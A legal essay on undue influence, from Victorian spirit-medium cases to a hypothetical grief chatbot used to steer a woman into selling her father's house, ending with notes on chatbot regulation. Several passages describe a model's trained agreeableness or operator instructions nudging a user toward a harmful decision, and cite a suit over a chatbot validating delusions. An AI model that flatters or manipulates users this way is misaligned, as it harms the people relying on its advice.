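A recipient can lose a gift without having done anything wrong. The best-known case, Allcard v Skinner (1887), concerned an Anglican sisterhood in London that worked among the poor. Miss Allcard joined it, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave money and railway stock inherited from her father to its head, Miss Skinner. One rule was that "the voice of thy Superior is the voice of God". Another forbade members to ask outsiders for advice without Skinner's consent.

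Allcard left Skinner's religious sisterhood in 1879. Six years later, in *Allcard v Skinner*, she sued to recover gifts of £10,171, roughly £1.35 million in 2020 money (Allen, 2022). The appeal judges found that nobody had deceived her and that Skinner had kept nothing for herself. They still presumed undue influence, because Allcard had been bound to obey Skinner and had no access to independent advice. She lost, however, because two of the three judges thought she had waited too long to sue.

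The rule has changed little since then. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), the Court of Appeal set aside a gift from Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, to Susan Osborn, a neighbor who shopped for him and brought him meals. He gave her £297,005, nearly 92% of the money he could readily use. The trial judge believed that the gift was Pritler's own idea and that Osborn had not pressured him. But nobody had told Pritler the size of the gift, or that cashing in his investments would bring a tax bill of nearly £50,000, far more than the cash he had left.

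Recipients most often defend a gift by showing that the giver had independent advice, but this doesn't always work. Nicholls points out that a person may fully understand a gift and still make it under another's influence, so the court has to ask whether the advice had an "emancipating effect". The trial judge in Allcard's case accepted that she would have rejected any warning as a temptation of the devil. He still thought advice was useful, because a recipient could insist on it and protect the gift from legal challenge without much risk of losing it. He ruled for Skinner, partly because he found that Allcard's family had already given her sound advice, but the appeal judges rejected that finding.

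Ridge finds that some judges and commentators think it is enough that the giver received advice, while others would give the advice little weight unless it helped her form an intention of her own. Ridge thinks advice that the giver ignored should count for more when the recipient gained nothing personally, and for less when there are signs that he exploited her.

### Why wills are harder to challenge in England

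In England the presumption of undue influence applies to gifts and contracts made during life, but not to wills. The law firm Blake Morgan's guide *Modernising wills law* explains that anyone who challenges a will on this ground must prove that somebody coerced the person who made it, that the coercion overpowered their wishes, and that they would otherwise have made a different will. Honest advice is not enough to prove undue influence over a will, but another firm, Sinclair Gibson, notes that it can be enough for a lifetime gift if the adviser had influence over the giver.

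In Hall v Hall, a nineteenth-century dispute over a husband's will, the judge explained to the jury how persuasion differs from undue influence. Relatives may appeal to his affection, gratitude or pity for someone who would otherwise be poor, but they may not wear him down until he gives in without being convinced. In Parfitt v Lawless, another case of the period, a Catholic woman left most of her property to a priest who had been her confessor for years and lived in her house. The court refused to presume undue influence from their relationship.

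The difference may be partly because people usually leave their property to those they trust, so a will in favor of a trusted person needs less explaining. A large lifetime gift can also leave the giver without enough to live on. But the rule protects some people badly, because by the time anyone challenges a will, the person who knew most about the pressure is dead. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed in *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* that courts should be able to infer undue influence over a will when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. Macfarlanes' *Modernising wills* explains that the person defending the will would then have to show that there was none. The Commission left the decision to the Government.

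American courts in the spiritualist era were less consistent. In a note on Judge Gresham's decision in *Thompson v. Hawks and Others* (1883), a case about a medium in Indiana, Wayland Benjamin wrote that many judges presumed undue influence when a patient left everything to a doctor or a believer left everything to a spiritual adviser. An American decision about a legacy to a medium is therefore an uncertain guide to how an English court would have ruled on the same will.

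### Jane Lyon and Daniel Home

The most famous spirit-medium case concerned lifetime gifts. Shortly before Charles Lyon died in 1859, he told his wife, Jane, that a change would come in seven years and that they would meet again. She took this to mean she would die in 1866. That summer, when she was about 75, she asked a photographer to copy a portrait of Charles. The photographer told her she needn't die to meet her husband, because he would come to her if she became a spiritualist. He later directed her to Daniel Dunglas Home, who was already famous for séances, gatherings to contact the dead, where witnesses said he had floated in the air.

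She called on Home on October 3, 1866. According to her sworn statement, Home recited the alphabet, and a rap sounded when he reached the letter the spirit wanted. The first message said that the spirit was Charles and that he loved her. A message a few days later said that he also loved "Daniel", who was to be their son. At about her fourth meeting with Home, another message told her to give him enough capital to bring him £700 a year. She went to the Bank of England to do this on October 10, a week after first meeting him.

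*Spirit-Rapping Extraordinary*, an 1868 report in the Southland Times, gives the later gifts as her lawyer described them in court.

| Date | What she gave Home |
|---|---|
| October 10, 1866 | About £24,000 in stock |
| Soon afterwards | A new will leaving him everything |
| December 10, 1866 | £6,700 in stock |
| January 19, 1867 | £30,000 in mortgages, though she kept the interest for life |
| February 21, 1867 | £2,290 in stock |

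Apart from the will, the gifts came to about £63,000 in less than five months, out of a fortune that the newspaper put at nearly £150,000. Home changed his surname to Lyon. The solicitor William Wilkinson prepared two deeds confirming the gifts, and no solicitor checked either for Mrs Lyon. In both, she declared that she was acting of her own free will and without any influence from Home. She had wanted her own bankers' brokers to handle the first transfer, but by her account Home insisted on using his.

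Home denied producing the messages. According to The Spectator's *Spiritual Powers* (1868), he said that such things had happened around him since childhood and that he had no control over them. He also said that Lyon had offered him £1,000 a year, and that when he said he disliked the idea, she threw her arms around him and told him it would be as he liked. She wrote him affectionate letters, including one urging him to eat oysters. Lyon said that when she sometimes told him he was "going too fast" with the alphabet, he replied that he knew beforehand what was coming.

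She came across as naturally shrewd when Home's barrister cross-examined her, the Spectator reported, and he presumably hoped this would show that she had known her own mind. She met Home seven years after her husband died, so she was not newly bereaved. The Spectator was baffled that she had given a fortune to a man she had seen four times, when the spirits had offered her nothing in return.

Lyon was asked whether she would have obeyed her husband so readily when he was alive, and she said "certainly not". Her answer suggests that a message from the dead can carry more weight than the person did in life, whereas the argument about simulated relatives is based on the idea that a message borrows the standing the person already had. She may have thought that a spirit knew things a living man could not. She also could not argue with raps on a table as easily as with Charles, and she had spent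 seven years expecting to join him.

Her answer isn't conclusive, because it helped her case and so gave her a reason to exaggerate. She had also clearly grown fond of Home himself, so nobody can tell how much she would have given him without any messages from her husband. She was still taking instructions from mediums, since a second medium told her to sue.

In 1868 Vice-Chancellor Giffard ruled for Mrs. Lyon, and Home had to return the £60,000, a round figure given by the Grey River Argus. Benjamin's note cites the case on mediums who benefit from messages they deliver. The court presumes that the medium had influence over the believer, and the medium's side has to prove that the believer acted voluntarily and understood the transaction. This is the usual rule for presumed undue influence, applied to the medium as the person the believer trusted. It did not depend on how much authority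 Charles Lyon had once had over his wife.

### Other messages that benefited a spiritualist

John Thompson of New Albany, Indiana, had outlived two wives when a family friend, Amanda Hawks, became a medium in the 1870s. She delivered messages from both of them and promised to "develop" him into a medium himself. He obeyed even trivial instructions, such as keeping the cow away from the rosebushes. He also brought Hawks coffee and delicacies to pass on to his wives.

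Thompson told several people that his wives had warned him against his only son and told him to "do well by" Hawks. In 1875, aged about 73, he made a will leaving her everything. Hawks testified that she and Thompson had never discussed his property or his son's inheritance, which Gresham found strange in such close friends. Gresham concluded that Hawks had artfully used Thompson's beliefs to turn him against his son and get his property, and he set the will aside. Thompson's mind was already weak when he came under her influence, so his case is weaker evidence than Lyon's of how messages from the dead affect a person in good health.

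In *Estate of Bishop* (1934), the Supreme Court of California considered the will of Frank Bishop, a widower who had left small sums to his sisters and nearly everything else to a spiritualist named Gertrude Dickson. Witnesses said that Dickson and her husband had made him a regular at their séances, where messages supposedly from his wife told him to make his will in Dickson's favor so that she could use the money for the Spiritualist Church. The messages also urged him to join his wife. He killed himself ten weeks after he signed the will.

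A jury found that Bishop had lacked the mental capacity to make a will and that the will resulted from fraud and undue influence. The appeal judges upheld the verdict in a few paragraphs. Other witnesses had described Bishop as rational and able to run his business, but the judges only had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to support the jury's findings.

A medium's message may profit someone other than the medium. *Spiritualist Sued*, a 1934 report in the Wanganui Chronicle, describes a London case brought by a widow, Signe Kirkwan, who had gone to séances for consolation after her husband's death in 1924. The medium, Marie Elfram, claimed to speak for a spirit called Edmund. At one séance, Kirkwan was told that she had her husband's permission to lend money to Percival Beddow, who published a spiritualist paper. She lent him £100 then and another £800 later, believing her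 husband wanted her to.

Beddow said he had regarded the money as gifts. Mr. Justice Goddard accepted that Beddow might sincerely believe in spiritualism, but had no doubt that he had set out to get all the money he could from Kirkwan. Goddard ordered Beddow to repay £900 and suggested that the public prosecutor or the police might take an interest. The newspaper doesn't give the legal ground for the order. Kirkwan said she had made loans, and Goddard may simply have agreed with her, so the case is weak authority on undue influence. But it resembles Martin's scheme more closely than the others do, because the words attributed to Kirkwan's husband benefited someone other than the person who spoke them.

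### When believers' wills survived a challenge

Belief in spirits did not by itself make a will invalid. The fullest discussion is in Robinson v. Adams, which the Maine court decided in 1870. Mary Green disliked her son-in-law and had tied up her property so that he couldn't get at it. Her only daughter, Mrs. Robinson, was to receive $500 a year while her husband lived and all the income from the estate if she outlived him. Green believed that her dead husband communicated with her through mediums, and there was evidence that she suspected her son-in-law of controlling his wife with the help of evil spirits.

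The daughter argued that her mother had been insane and, separately, that other people and the supposed spirit of her father had unduly influenced the mother. A jury upheld the will. The daughter appealed, partly on the ground that any influence from spirit messages, however slight, should have voided the will.

Judge Kent, writing for the appeal court, disagreed. He reasoned that people may take advice from anyone, so long as nobody deceives them. A religious man may pray about his will and give weight to what he believes is the answer, or take account of a dream. Green could likewise treat a message from her husband as a friendly suggestion, as she would have treated a letter from him when he was alive. But if she had given up her own judgment and done as the spirit told her, the will would have been her husband's.

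The lawyer for Green's daughter asked the trial judge to tell the jury that the will was void if Green believed her husband had dictated it and acted on that belief. The judge agreed, saying that he had already told them so in substance, and Kent approved: "If they dictated the will, it was void." The jury must therefore have decided that Green's husband had only advised her. Benjamin's note on the case can be misleading, because one sentence says in effect that Green's belief in the dictation did not show undue influence. He gives the correct rule in his next few lines, but anyone who relied on that sentence alone would think the court had tolerated dictation from the dead.

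In December 1874 the people defending the will withdrew, and by agreement the court refused to give it effect. The daughter paid $3,000 of the estate's approximately $27,000 to relatives who might otherwise have inherited something.

In a Wisconsin case, Smith's Will, the court upheld the will of a man who believed that mediums brought him messages from his dead wife. He also consulted them about his business and his inventions, and speculated on their advice. As Benjamin tells it, Smith thought that some spirits were reliable and others deceitful, so he followed the messages that agreed with his own judgment and ignored the rest as the work of deceivers. The judges saw little sign that he was unusually open to influence.

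Smith's method made it hard for anyone to push him towards something he didn't already want. It would have protected him less against a medium who learned what he wanted and told him to go ahead. A man half inclined to risk his savings on an invention might well do so once he thinks his dead wife approves, and he would still be following his own judgment as the court understood it.

In *O'Dell v. Goff* (1907), Justice Carpenter considered the case of John Goff, a Michigan businessman who had left most of his $41,000 to found a home for poor and aged mediums. Goff also left small legacies to mediums he had consulted and $1,800 to his "reputed son". He was convinced that his wife had been unfaithful and that the boy wasn't his. He may have believed this before he became a spiritualist, but there was evidence that he would have changed his mind if spirit messages hadn't kept confirming his belief.

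The jury rejected Goff's will. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the first judge had made mistakes about the evidence, so it did not decide whether the will was valid. Carpenter held that spiritualism was no more a sign of insanity than any other faith. But a will would still be invalid if the person who made it had followed the spirits "blindly and implicitly", and he thought there was enough evidence that Goff had done so for a jury to consider.

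Goff's case shows that a message can change a will without containing an order. If spirits told him only that the boy was not his son, he could have decided for himself to leave the boy very little. Helen could likewise decide for herself to sell after months of invented stories about her father and Martin. Kent's distinction between advice and dictation fits this kind of influence poorly, because a false statement of fact is neither.

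### What separated the cases

Judges never set out a special test for messages from the dead, but the same few circumstances seem to have mattered each time.

| Case | Who gained | How the person treated the messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon v Home, 1868 (gifts) | The medium | Gave about £24,000 within a week | Court set the gifts aside |
| Robinson v. Adams, 1870 (will) | The daughter and her descendants, through trustees | As advice, on the jury's apparent view | Appeal court upheld the verdict for the will; the parties later settled |
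| Smith's Will (will) | Not reported | Followed them only if he agreed | Court upheld the will |
| Thompson v. Hawks, 1883 (will) | The medium | Obeyed even trivial orders | Court set the will aside |
| O'Dell v. Goff, 1907 (will) | Mostly a planned home for mediums | Disputed | Appeal court ordered a new trial |
| Estate of Bishop, 1934 (will) | A spiritualist who held séances with her husband | Acted only on the spirits' directions, some witnesses said | Appeal court upheld the verdict against the will |
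| Kirkwan's suit, 1934 (loans) | A publisher of spiritualist propaganda | Lent money to please her husband | Court ordered repayment |

#### Whether the channel benefited

Mediums and their allies did badly in court when the messages called for money to go to them. Green's will gave nothing to a medium, as far as Kent's account shows, and its opponents had much less to object to. In Goff's case, Carpenter called it "a significant circumstance" that many of the messages came through mediums who stood to benefit.

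A personal benefit makes a court suspicious, but a court can presume undue influence without one. In Skinner's case, the judges presumed it even though she had spent the gifts on the poor. Sincerity is no defense either. In Quek v Beggs, an Australian case that Ridge discusses, a dying woman gave most of her property to her Baptist pastor because she believed that God had asked her to. The court set the gifts aside, although the pastor may well have believed it too.

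#### Whether the person tested the messages

Smith checked what the spirits told him, while Thompson carried coffee to his dead wives. Most people are somewhere in between, and a court can only guess at their state of mind from what they did. Obedience in small matters, such as a cow and some rosebushes, is useful evidence because people rarely have strong opinions of their own about them. How quickly a person acted is also useful evidence. Lyon had a week to think about £24,000, and the messages continued throughout.

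A signed statement is much weaker evidence. Lyon declared in two deeds that she was acting freely, but anyone who could persuade her to give away the money could also have persuaded her to sign that. The solicitor's wording mainly shows that somebody expected a challenge.

#### Isolation

Hawks was apparently the only medium Thompson ever consulted, so he had no messages from other mediums to compare with hers. Mrs. Quek had cut herself off from her children and relied almost entirely on the pastor and his wife. In Morley v Loughnan (1893), an English court set aside gifts from a rich man with epilepsy to his paid companion, who had converted him to a strict religious sect. The two had lived together in seclusion for seven years, and the companion had received nearly all of the rich man's money.

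Lyon was not shut away like this. She used her own bankers and evidently met at least one other medium. But Home's brokers and Wilkinson's deeds kept the people who usually looked after her interests out of the largest transactions. A court can give that exclusion more weight than the number of friends she had.

#### Independent advice

No recipient in these cases saved a gift by showing that a good independent adviser had gone through it with the giver. A competent solicitor would have asked Lyon why she was giving a stranger £24,000, and she might have said that her dead husband had told her to. She might still have gone ahead, as Allcard might have. But she would have heard the question from someone outside the séances, and Home would have had a much stronger case.

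Courts sometimes expect the recipient of a gift to do more than suggest that the giver see a lawyer. In Hartigan, an Australian case that Ridge describes, a pregnant mother of two gave her farm to the Hare Krishna movement because she had misread its scriptures as requiring the gift. Although nobody had set out to mislead her, the judge held that the movement's representatives should have corrected her mistake and arranged independent advice, and he allowed her to undo the gift.

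Seven cases are too few to show how much weight each circumstance carried, and some judges may have been hostile to spiritualism itself. An English judge had called it "mischievous nonsense", and Green's daughter urged the Maine court to agree with him. The cases that reach a judgment are also unusual, because people seldom pay for a lawsuit of this kind unless their case is strong. Allen counts three English religious-influence cases since 1900 in which a court ruled on undue influence, and the challenger won all three. Challengers also won in six Australian cases since 2000. These results don't show that a typical gift made on religious grounds is open to challenge. The records also can't show how many believers received similar messages and kept their money.

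### Why judges could leave the spirits out

Giffard could decide who should have the money without deciding whether spirits were real, although The Spectator thought that Lyon's suit would to some extent test that question. If Home invented the messages, he deceived Lyon. Even if he sincerely believed in them, he had great influence over a woman who trusted him, and he had to show that she had made the gifts freely.

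Courts found it harder to avoid the question of whether spirits exist when somebody claimed that the believer was insane. In Green's case, the judge read the jury a definition of insanity that required her to believe in something that did not exist, and nobody could prove that her husband's spirit did not exist. The judge allowed the jurors to find an insane delusion if they were convinced that her belief could not possibly be true. He also told them that people may hold beliefs that others find absurd without being insane. A man may believe in the second coming of Christ, for example, but something has gone wrong if he concludes that he is Christ.

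In Michigan, Carpenter went further and ruled out evidence from either side on whether spiritualism was true. Goff's executors could not try to prove it, and his son's lawyers should not have argued that it was false. He wrote that courts have no means of deciding whether a religious faith is sound. They could still consider how the faith had affected Goff's freedom to choose.

Under Kent's rule, undue influence did not depend on whether the messages really came from the dead. Green was free to listen to anyone, so her will could be valid even if she had followed a spirit's advice. But if she had surrendered her judgment to her husband, the will would have been void even if his spirit had really spoken, just as it would have been if he had dictated it while alive.

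## Whether undue-influence law can reach those behind a simulation

No court seems to have decided a case in which somebody sold, gave away or bequeathed property on the advice of a simulated relative. A judge would have to apply existing rules to new facts, as judges once did with mediums. Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, and that AI systems pursue purposes that humans define. A simulation can't own or return a house, so a court would look for the person or company behind it. For Helen's sale, that could be Martin, the provider or Helen herself.

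### If Martin wrote the instructions

The closest precedent is probably *Russo v. Miller* (1989), from Maine's Supreme Judicial Court, which also involved cheap land and a persuader with a hidden link to the buyer. Sandra Russo, who had a long history of psychiatric illness, came home from the hospital in October 1985 after an overdose. A neighbor, Marlis Goldschmidt, visited her several times, suggested that she sell her land to make a good life for herself, and told her it was worth $25,000 to $30,000. Goldschmidt and her husband then introduced Russo to James and Daniel Miller, who bought about eight acres for $25,000 and paid the couple a $500 finder's fee. By the end of 1986 the Millers had a contract to resell the land for at least $58,000, but the deal fell through.

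The Millers argued that they had not influenced Russo themselves. She had set the terms, insisted on signing the day they met, and told their lawyer that she was acting of her own free will. The court nevertheless upheld an order undoing the sale. It adopted the definition of undue influence in the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law: unfair persuasion by someone who dominates the victim, or who she is "justified in assuming" will not act against her welfare. The court found that Russo could assume this about the Goldschmidts and treated them as the Millers' undisclosed agents.

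Helen's case is simpler in one respect, because Martin is both the persuader and the buyer. He only uses the chatbot to deliver his message, as he might use a forged letter. As with the mediums, a judge could rule on the sale without deciding what the dead man really wanted.

The relationship of trust is harder to establish. Jane Lyon knew that Home was delivering her husband's messages, so the court could ask how much she trusted him. Helen trusted her father and didn't know Martin had any part in the advice. Her best argument is that she could fairly assume a brother who set up a simulation to comfort her wouldn't use it to buy her house cheaply. If a friendly neighbor was close enough for a relationship of trust in Russo's case, a brother should be too.

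California's definition of undue influence, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, might help her. Courts there must consider the influencer's "apparent authority", for example as a family member or spiritual adviser. A judge could take this to include the authority Martin gained by making the simulation of their father say his words, though no judge seems to have considered the point.

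Martin gained about $100,000, but people often sell to relatives at a discount. A quarter off is much less suspicious than the price the Millers paid for Russo's land, which they expected to resell for more than double. Martin would have far more to explain if he had paid $150,000.

Russo had consulted no lawyer, broker or appraiser, and the court counted this in her favor. Suppose Helen did see a lawyer, who told her the house was worth $400,000. She might have replied that she knew this and that her father had wanted Martin to have the house. To free her from Martin's influence, the lawyer would have had to ask how she knew what her father wanted, and then who had set up the chatbot.

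Helen is also in much better health than Russo was. Her grief could count as "emotional distress", which California lists as evidence of vulnerability, and Martin knew about it. So her case is good but not certain. In Maine she would need clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than in most civil cases. If she won, she would get the house back and would presumably have to return the $300,000.

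She would be worse off if Martin had steered her into selling to a friend of his who knew nothing about the simulation. Under the Restatement, a buyer who pays in good faith, with no reason to know of an outsider's undue influence, keeps the property. But Page explains in *By Whom Undue Influence May Be Exerted* that a court can undo a gift, or any other transaction in which the beneficiary gave nothing of value, even when a third person did all the influencing.

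### What a chat log would prove

Nobody transcribed the raps at Home's séances, but Helen's conversations are probably saved with dates, and lawyers can often obtain such records. Cozen O'Connor's *A Caution About Using AI Tools During Estate Planning* warns clients that whatever they type into a public AI tool may be disclosed in a lawsuit. The log would show how often the house came up, whether Helen argued, and how soon afterwards she agreed to sell. The dates would also protect Martin if he were innocent and Helen had invented the story of the simulation after house prices rose.

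The most damaging evidence against Martin is the line in the instructions, which he could delete. The replies alone wouldn't reveal that line, because "Let him have it, love" could equally have come from something Helen said about her father or from the model's tendency to agree with her. If the instructions survived, an expert could rerun the conversation with and without Martin's line. If the reply favored Martin in, say, 90 of 100 runs with the line and 40 of 100 without it, the court would know that the line made a large difference, but not that it produced the particular reply Helen read. The test would also be less convincing if the provider had since replaced the model.

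Even a complete log doesn't show what Helen was thinking. "OK Dad, I'll do it" looks like obedience, but she might have already decided for other reasons and typed it to be nice to a chatbot.

### If the provider steered the conversation

Now suppose Martin wrote nothing and never knew about the simulation. Helen pays a company $8 a month, and the model advised her to sell because its training favored soothing replies. Like a medium, the company earns money by supplying words attributed to the dead to someone who values them. But Home received about £60,000 from Lyon, while the company receives $96 a year from Helen.

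The only transaction between Helen and the company that a court could undo is her subscription. Martin, who bought the house in good faith for $300,000, would keep it. Helen could lose $100,000 and be unable to recover it from anyone under undue-influence law, however badly the company had behaved.

The company can also argue that it disclosed that the messages were simulated, whereas Home told Lyon that his came from spirits. This defense is reasonable if Helen understood how the software produces its replies, but weaker if the company's advertisements invited her to "ask Dad what he thinks".

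Home knew Lyon personally and knew she was rich. A company with thousands of users probably doesn't know about Helen's house, and a court that examines the particular relationship between the two parties will find little there. But if the company has 10,000 users and its training leads one in a hundred into a bad decision, it harms 100 people whom nobody at the company could name.

The lack of intent is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The judges in Allcard's case presumed undue influence against Skinner although she had deceived nobody. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue more generally in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner state, since courts routinely infer or impute it. According to Marks in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin call AI systems "risky agents without intentions" and propose to govern them by objective standards.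 A court that accepted either approach could hold the company responsible for how it trained the model, but it still couldn't use undue influence to undo the sale to Martin.

Often there will be no transaction for a court to reverse. After months of conversation, Helen might come to believe that her father never forgave her aunt, and stop phoning her. Losing that contact may matter more to her than losing $100,000. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* describes similar gaps in British law when an AI companion gradually makes a user's political views more intolerant. Some of this gap is probably deliberate, since few people would want judges to decide whether a conversation had given someone the wrong idea of her father.

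### If Helen wrote the instructions herself

When Helen writes the instructions and Martin only makes an offer, she has no case against him, because nobody else's influence displaced her judgment. Judge Kent thought that people making a will may consider a dream, and advice from a simulation based on Helen's own description of her father is not very different.

Martin could still exploit a simulation that he didn't set up. Knowing that it tends to agree with her, he might say, "Ask Dad if he remembers promising me the house." If it confirms a promise he made up, he has used her trust in it almost as effectively as if he had written the instructions. A court might well call this unfair persuasion, but Helen would need evidence that he expected the answer, such as a text message to a friend.

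### When a simulation has opinions about an estate

In *When Death Is Not the End*, the New York lawyer Katherine Forrest (2025) imagines a griefbot with views on how a court should decide a will contest. In another of her examples, a grandchild, Johnny, wants to buy a car with money from a trust fund, and someone asks a simulation of his grandmother whether this is a good use of the money. Forrest leaves open whether the simulation's views should have "any weight at all".

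The answer should have almost no weight as evidence of what the grandmother wanted. In a will contest, the court needs to know what she intended when she signed. Her letters and recordings are evidence of that, but she never said the words that software generated after her death. The judge can read any letter the answer is based on, and an answer based on the description Johnny typed is evidence only of what he wrote.

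The Arizona appeals court reasoned similarly about Christopher Pelkey's avatar. Bot Mutiny reports that the court found the video unreliable and noted that no earlier Arizona case had dealt with this kind of evidence. The ruling concerned a criminal sentence and doesn't bind a judge in a dispute over a will, but an invented statement is just as unreliable when it concerns money instead of forgiveness.

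A system that plays back real recordings is different, because the grandmother did say those words. Even then, a recorded wish is usually not a will, because in most places a will needs a signature and witnesses. Johnny's trustees may listen to the recording, but the trust document governs their decision. If they did whatever a generative simulation advised, they would hand the decision to whoever had set it up, quite possibly Johnny.

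Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja (2020), in *On Living and Undead Wills*, note that a letter or video can't clear up its own ambiguities or adapt to changed circumstances. They see a possible use here for AI systems that would reproduce how a dead person thought and argued. Suppose Ruth, the piano teacher, left her piano to "whichever grandchild will use it", and two of them play. A simulation of Ruth could offer an opinion. But Forrest and Gressel, in the podcast episode *Griefbots and the Digital Afterlife*, raise the possibility that each sibling makes a different version of the same parent. If two simulated Ruths disagreed, the judge would have to compare them with her letters to see which was more faithful, so the judge could just as well start with the letters.

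Forrest also suggests that people could use their wills to permit or forbid a griefbot, and could make a bequest depend on whether the heirs comply. That would give Martin a financial reason to respect his father's refusal, provided somebody would notice if he didn't.

### Whether courts should extend the doctrine

Few undue-influence claims reach a verdict. In *The New Undue Influence*, the law professors Horton and Weisbord reviewed 6,817 probate and trust matters in California and found 175 undue-influence disputes. Of these, 121 settled and only nine reached a verdict. Judges decided eight of the nine without a jury, and the alleged wrongdoer won all eight. A claimant won the ninth, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work.

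California also allows double damages and legal fees against people who exert undue influence in bad faith. Nobody in the data recovered either, but the threat seems to have affected settlements. Claimants who relied on this or other recent laws, such as those on elder abuse, settled for an average of 51.9% of what they would have received by winning at trial, compared with 31.5% for those who used only the traditional doctrine. The researchers could see the terms of only 57 settlements, and claimants with better evidence may have been more likely to use the new laws, so the laws may not explain the whole difference.

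Helen and Martin would therefore probably settle, and the chat log would be Helen's main bargaining tool. Another family may already have privately settled a dispute about a simulated relative.

Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, argues that courts should stop applying the doctrine to wills. She tests her view on a case that seems to count against it. In 1988 Roger Jacobs befriended Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman estranged from her family, and began visiting her daily. She gave him a power of attorney and made a will leaving him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. He used the power to transfer about $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend, while Lakatosh lived in squalor. After she died, a court rejected the will.

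Spivack replies that the doctrine did nothing for Lakatosh while Jacobs was robbing her, and that it benefited relatives who had abandoned her. The court could also have rejected the will on other grounds. Spivack thinks the doctrine is so vague that judges and juries use it to keep money in families and to penalize relationships they find odd, and that it wrongly assumes people make their choices alone. Thomas Aquinas reasoned that even someone who acts out of fear is making a choice. So Spivack considers it futile to search for a will entirely free of other people's influence.

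Her point about choice applies strongly to Helen, whose father shaped her judgment for decades before any software imitated him. A court might never manage to separate her own will from his influence. If courts presumed undue influence whenever a seller had consulted a simulated parent, honest buyers would also suffer, since they can't know whether a seller has done so. Courts might also treat users of these simulations as unable to manage their own property, much as some judges treated spiritualists.

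But Spivack is writing about wills, which people usually contest after the person who made them has died. Helen is alive, can testify, and could get her house back. The California data also weaken the charge of favoritism, at least for the counties studied, because claimants from the dead person's family did no better than others. The concept of undue influence is indeed vague, and *Assessing Undue Influence* (2016) describes how expert witnesses struggle without a clear definition, though it credits California's statute with making the concept clearer.

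A court could avoid the vaguest part of the doctrine by asking what Martin did rather than how free Helen's will was. He secretly controlled a source of advice she thought was independent of him, and he profited from it. A court could find that unfair without a special rule for simulations, and the same reasoning would not affect a user who wrote her own instructions or whoever bought from her.

### Fraud, elder abuse, consumer protection and fiduciary duty

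Helen might do better with a different claim.

| Ground | What Helen would have to show | Against Martin | Against the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undue influence | Unfair persuasion by someone she trusted | Fairly strong | Weak, since the company has no part in the sale |
| Fraud | Deliberate deception that led her to sell | Strong if he invented the wish | Weak unless it lied about the product |
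| Elder financial abuse in California | That she is 65 or over, or a dependent adult, and lost property through undue influence or other wrongdoing | Strong if she qualifies | Doubtful |
| Consumer protection | An unfair or misleading business practice | Not available, since he isn't a business | Best suited to hidden advertising |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | A duty of loyalty, and a breach of it | Uncertain | Untested |

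Fraud fits Martin's conduct best if he made up their father's wish. Helen wouldn't have to prove a special relationship of trust, or that her judgment gave way. If their father did want him to have the house, fraud is harder to show, because the statement was true and Martin hid only his part in delivering it. Undue influence would then be the more useful claim.

Elder-abuse laws can add to either claim. Counsel Stack's *California § 15610.30* covers anyone who takes an elder's property by undue influence or assists in taking it, and the California Legislature defines an elder as a person of 65 or over. Under the Maine Legislature's *§1022. Undue influence*, courts presume undue influence when an elderly person who depends on others sells real estate to a close relative for less than its full value without independent counsel. Neither law would help a healthy woman of 45, but if Helen met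 Maine's description, Martin would have to show that she sold freely, and she wouldn't need to explain whether she had trusted Martin or her father.

Consumer protection law is better suited to a company with many users, because a regulator can act against a practice without proving what it did to each person. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues that the law should prohibit undisclosed promotion in emotional conversations with chatbots, including those that imitate the dead. He writes that the harm to one user may look trivial but is large across an industry. Such a ban would cover a simulated grandmother who mentions her favorite brand of eggs without disclosing that the brand paid for it. It wouldn't cover a simulated father who tells Helen to sell because the model learned to be agreeable, since nobody is advertising anything.

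People have begun to sue AI companies on other grounds. Fortune (2025) reports that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, accuse OpenAI of supplying a defective product that validated his delusions about her. Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, also favors product liability for companion chatbots. But product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and Helen's loss is a bad bargain. Barnes & Thornburg's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) describes a suit closer to her situation because it concerns advice. A user asked an AI tool how to escape a settlement, and the other party then accused OpenAI of interfering with the agreement.

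In the most ambitious proposal, Marks would hold some AI companies to fiduciary duties like those lawyers owe their clients. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company to take kickbacks or exploit a user's emotional reliance, and a duty of confidentiality would protect what the user reveals. Whether a company owed these duties would depend on how it markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself, and how users actually rely on it. Companies couldn't escape the duties through standard terms of service. Marks thinks courts could start imposing them now, without new legislation, though he acknowledges that an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries never took hold in law.

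A company that sells "your father's advice, whenever you need it" would be a natural target for an undue-influence claim. The argument is weaker for the general chatbots many users rely on, because Marks distinguishes systems marketed for a trusted role from those to which users attribute an authority never claimed for them.

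## Which design rules and laws would limit the influence

Helen can ask a court to undo the sale of her father's house only after she has lost it. Design rules could protect her before the sale, by barring the simulation from recommending it or by requiring that she be told Martin wrote the simulation's instructions. Several governments have begun to regulate chatbots that people become attached to, mostly with artificial friends and romantic partners in mind.

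### The law in late 2026

#### China

China has the most detailed rules. Five government agencies issued its Interim Measures on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures apply to services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to give the public continuing emotional interaction. A simulated relative fits this description but a work assistant doesn't, so it is unclear whether the Measures apply when a user asks a work assistant to reply as her grandmother. The law firm also thinks they probably don't apply to providers outside China.

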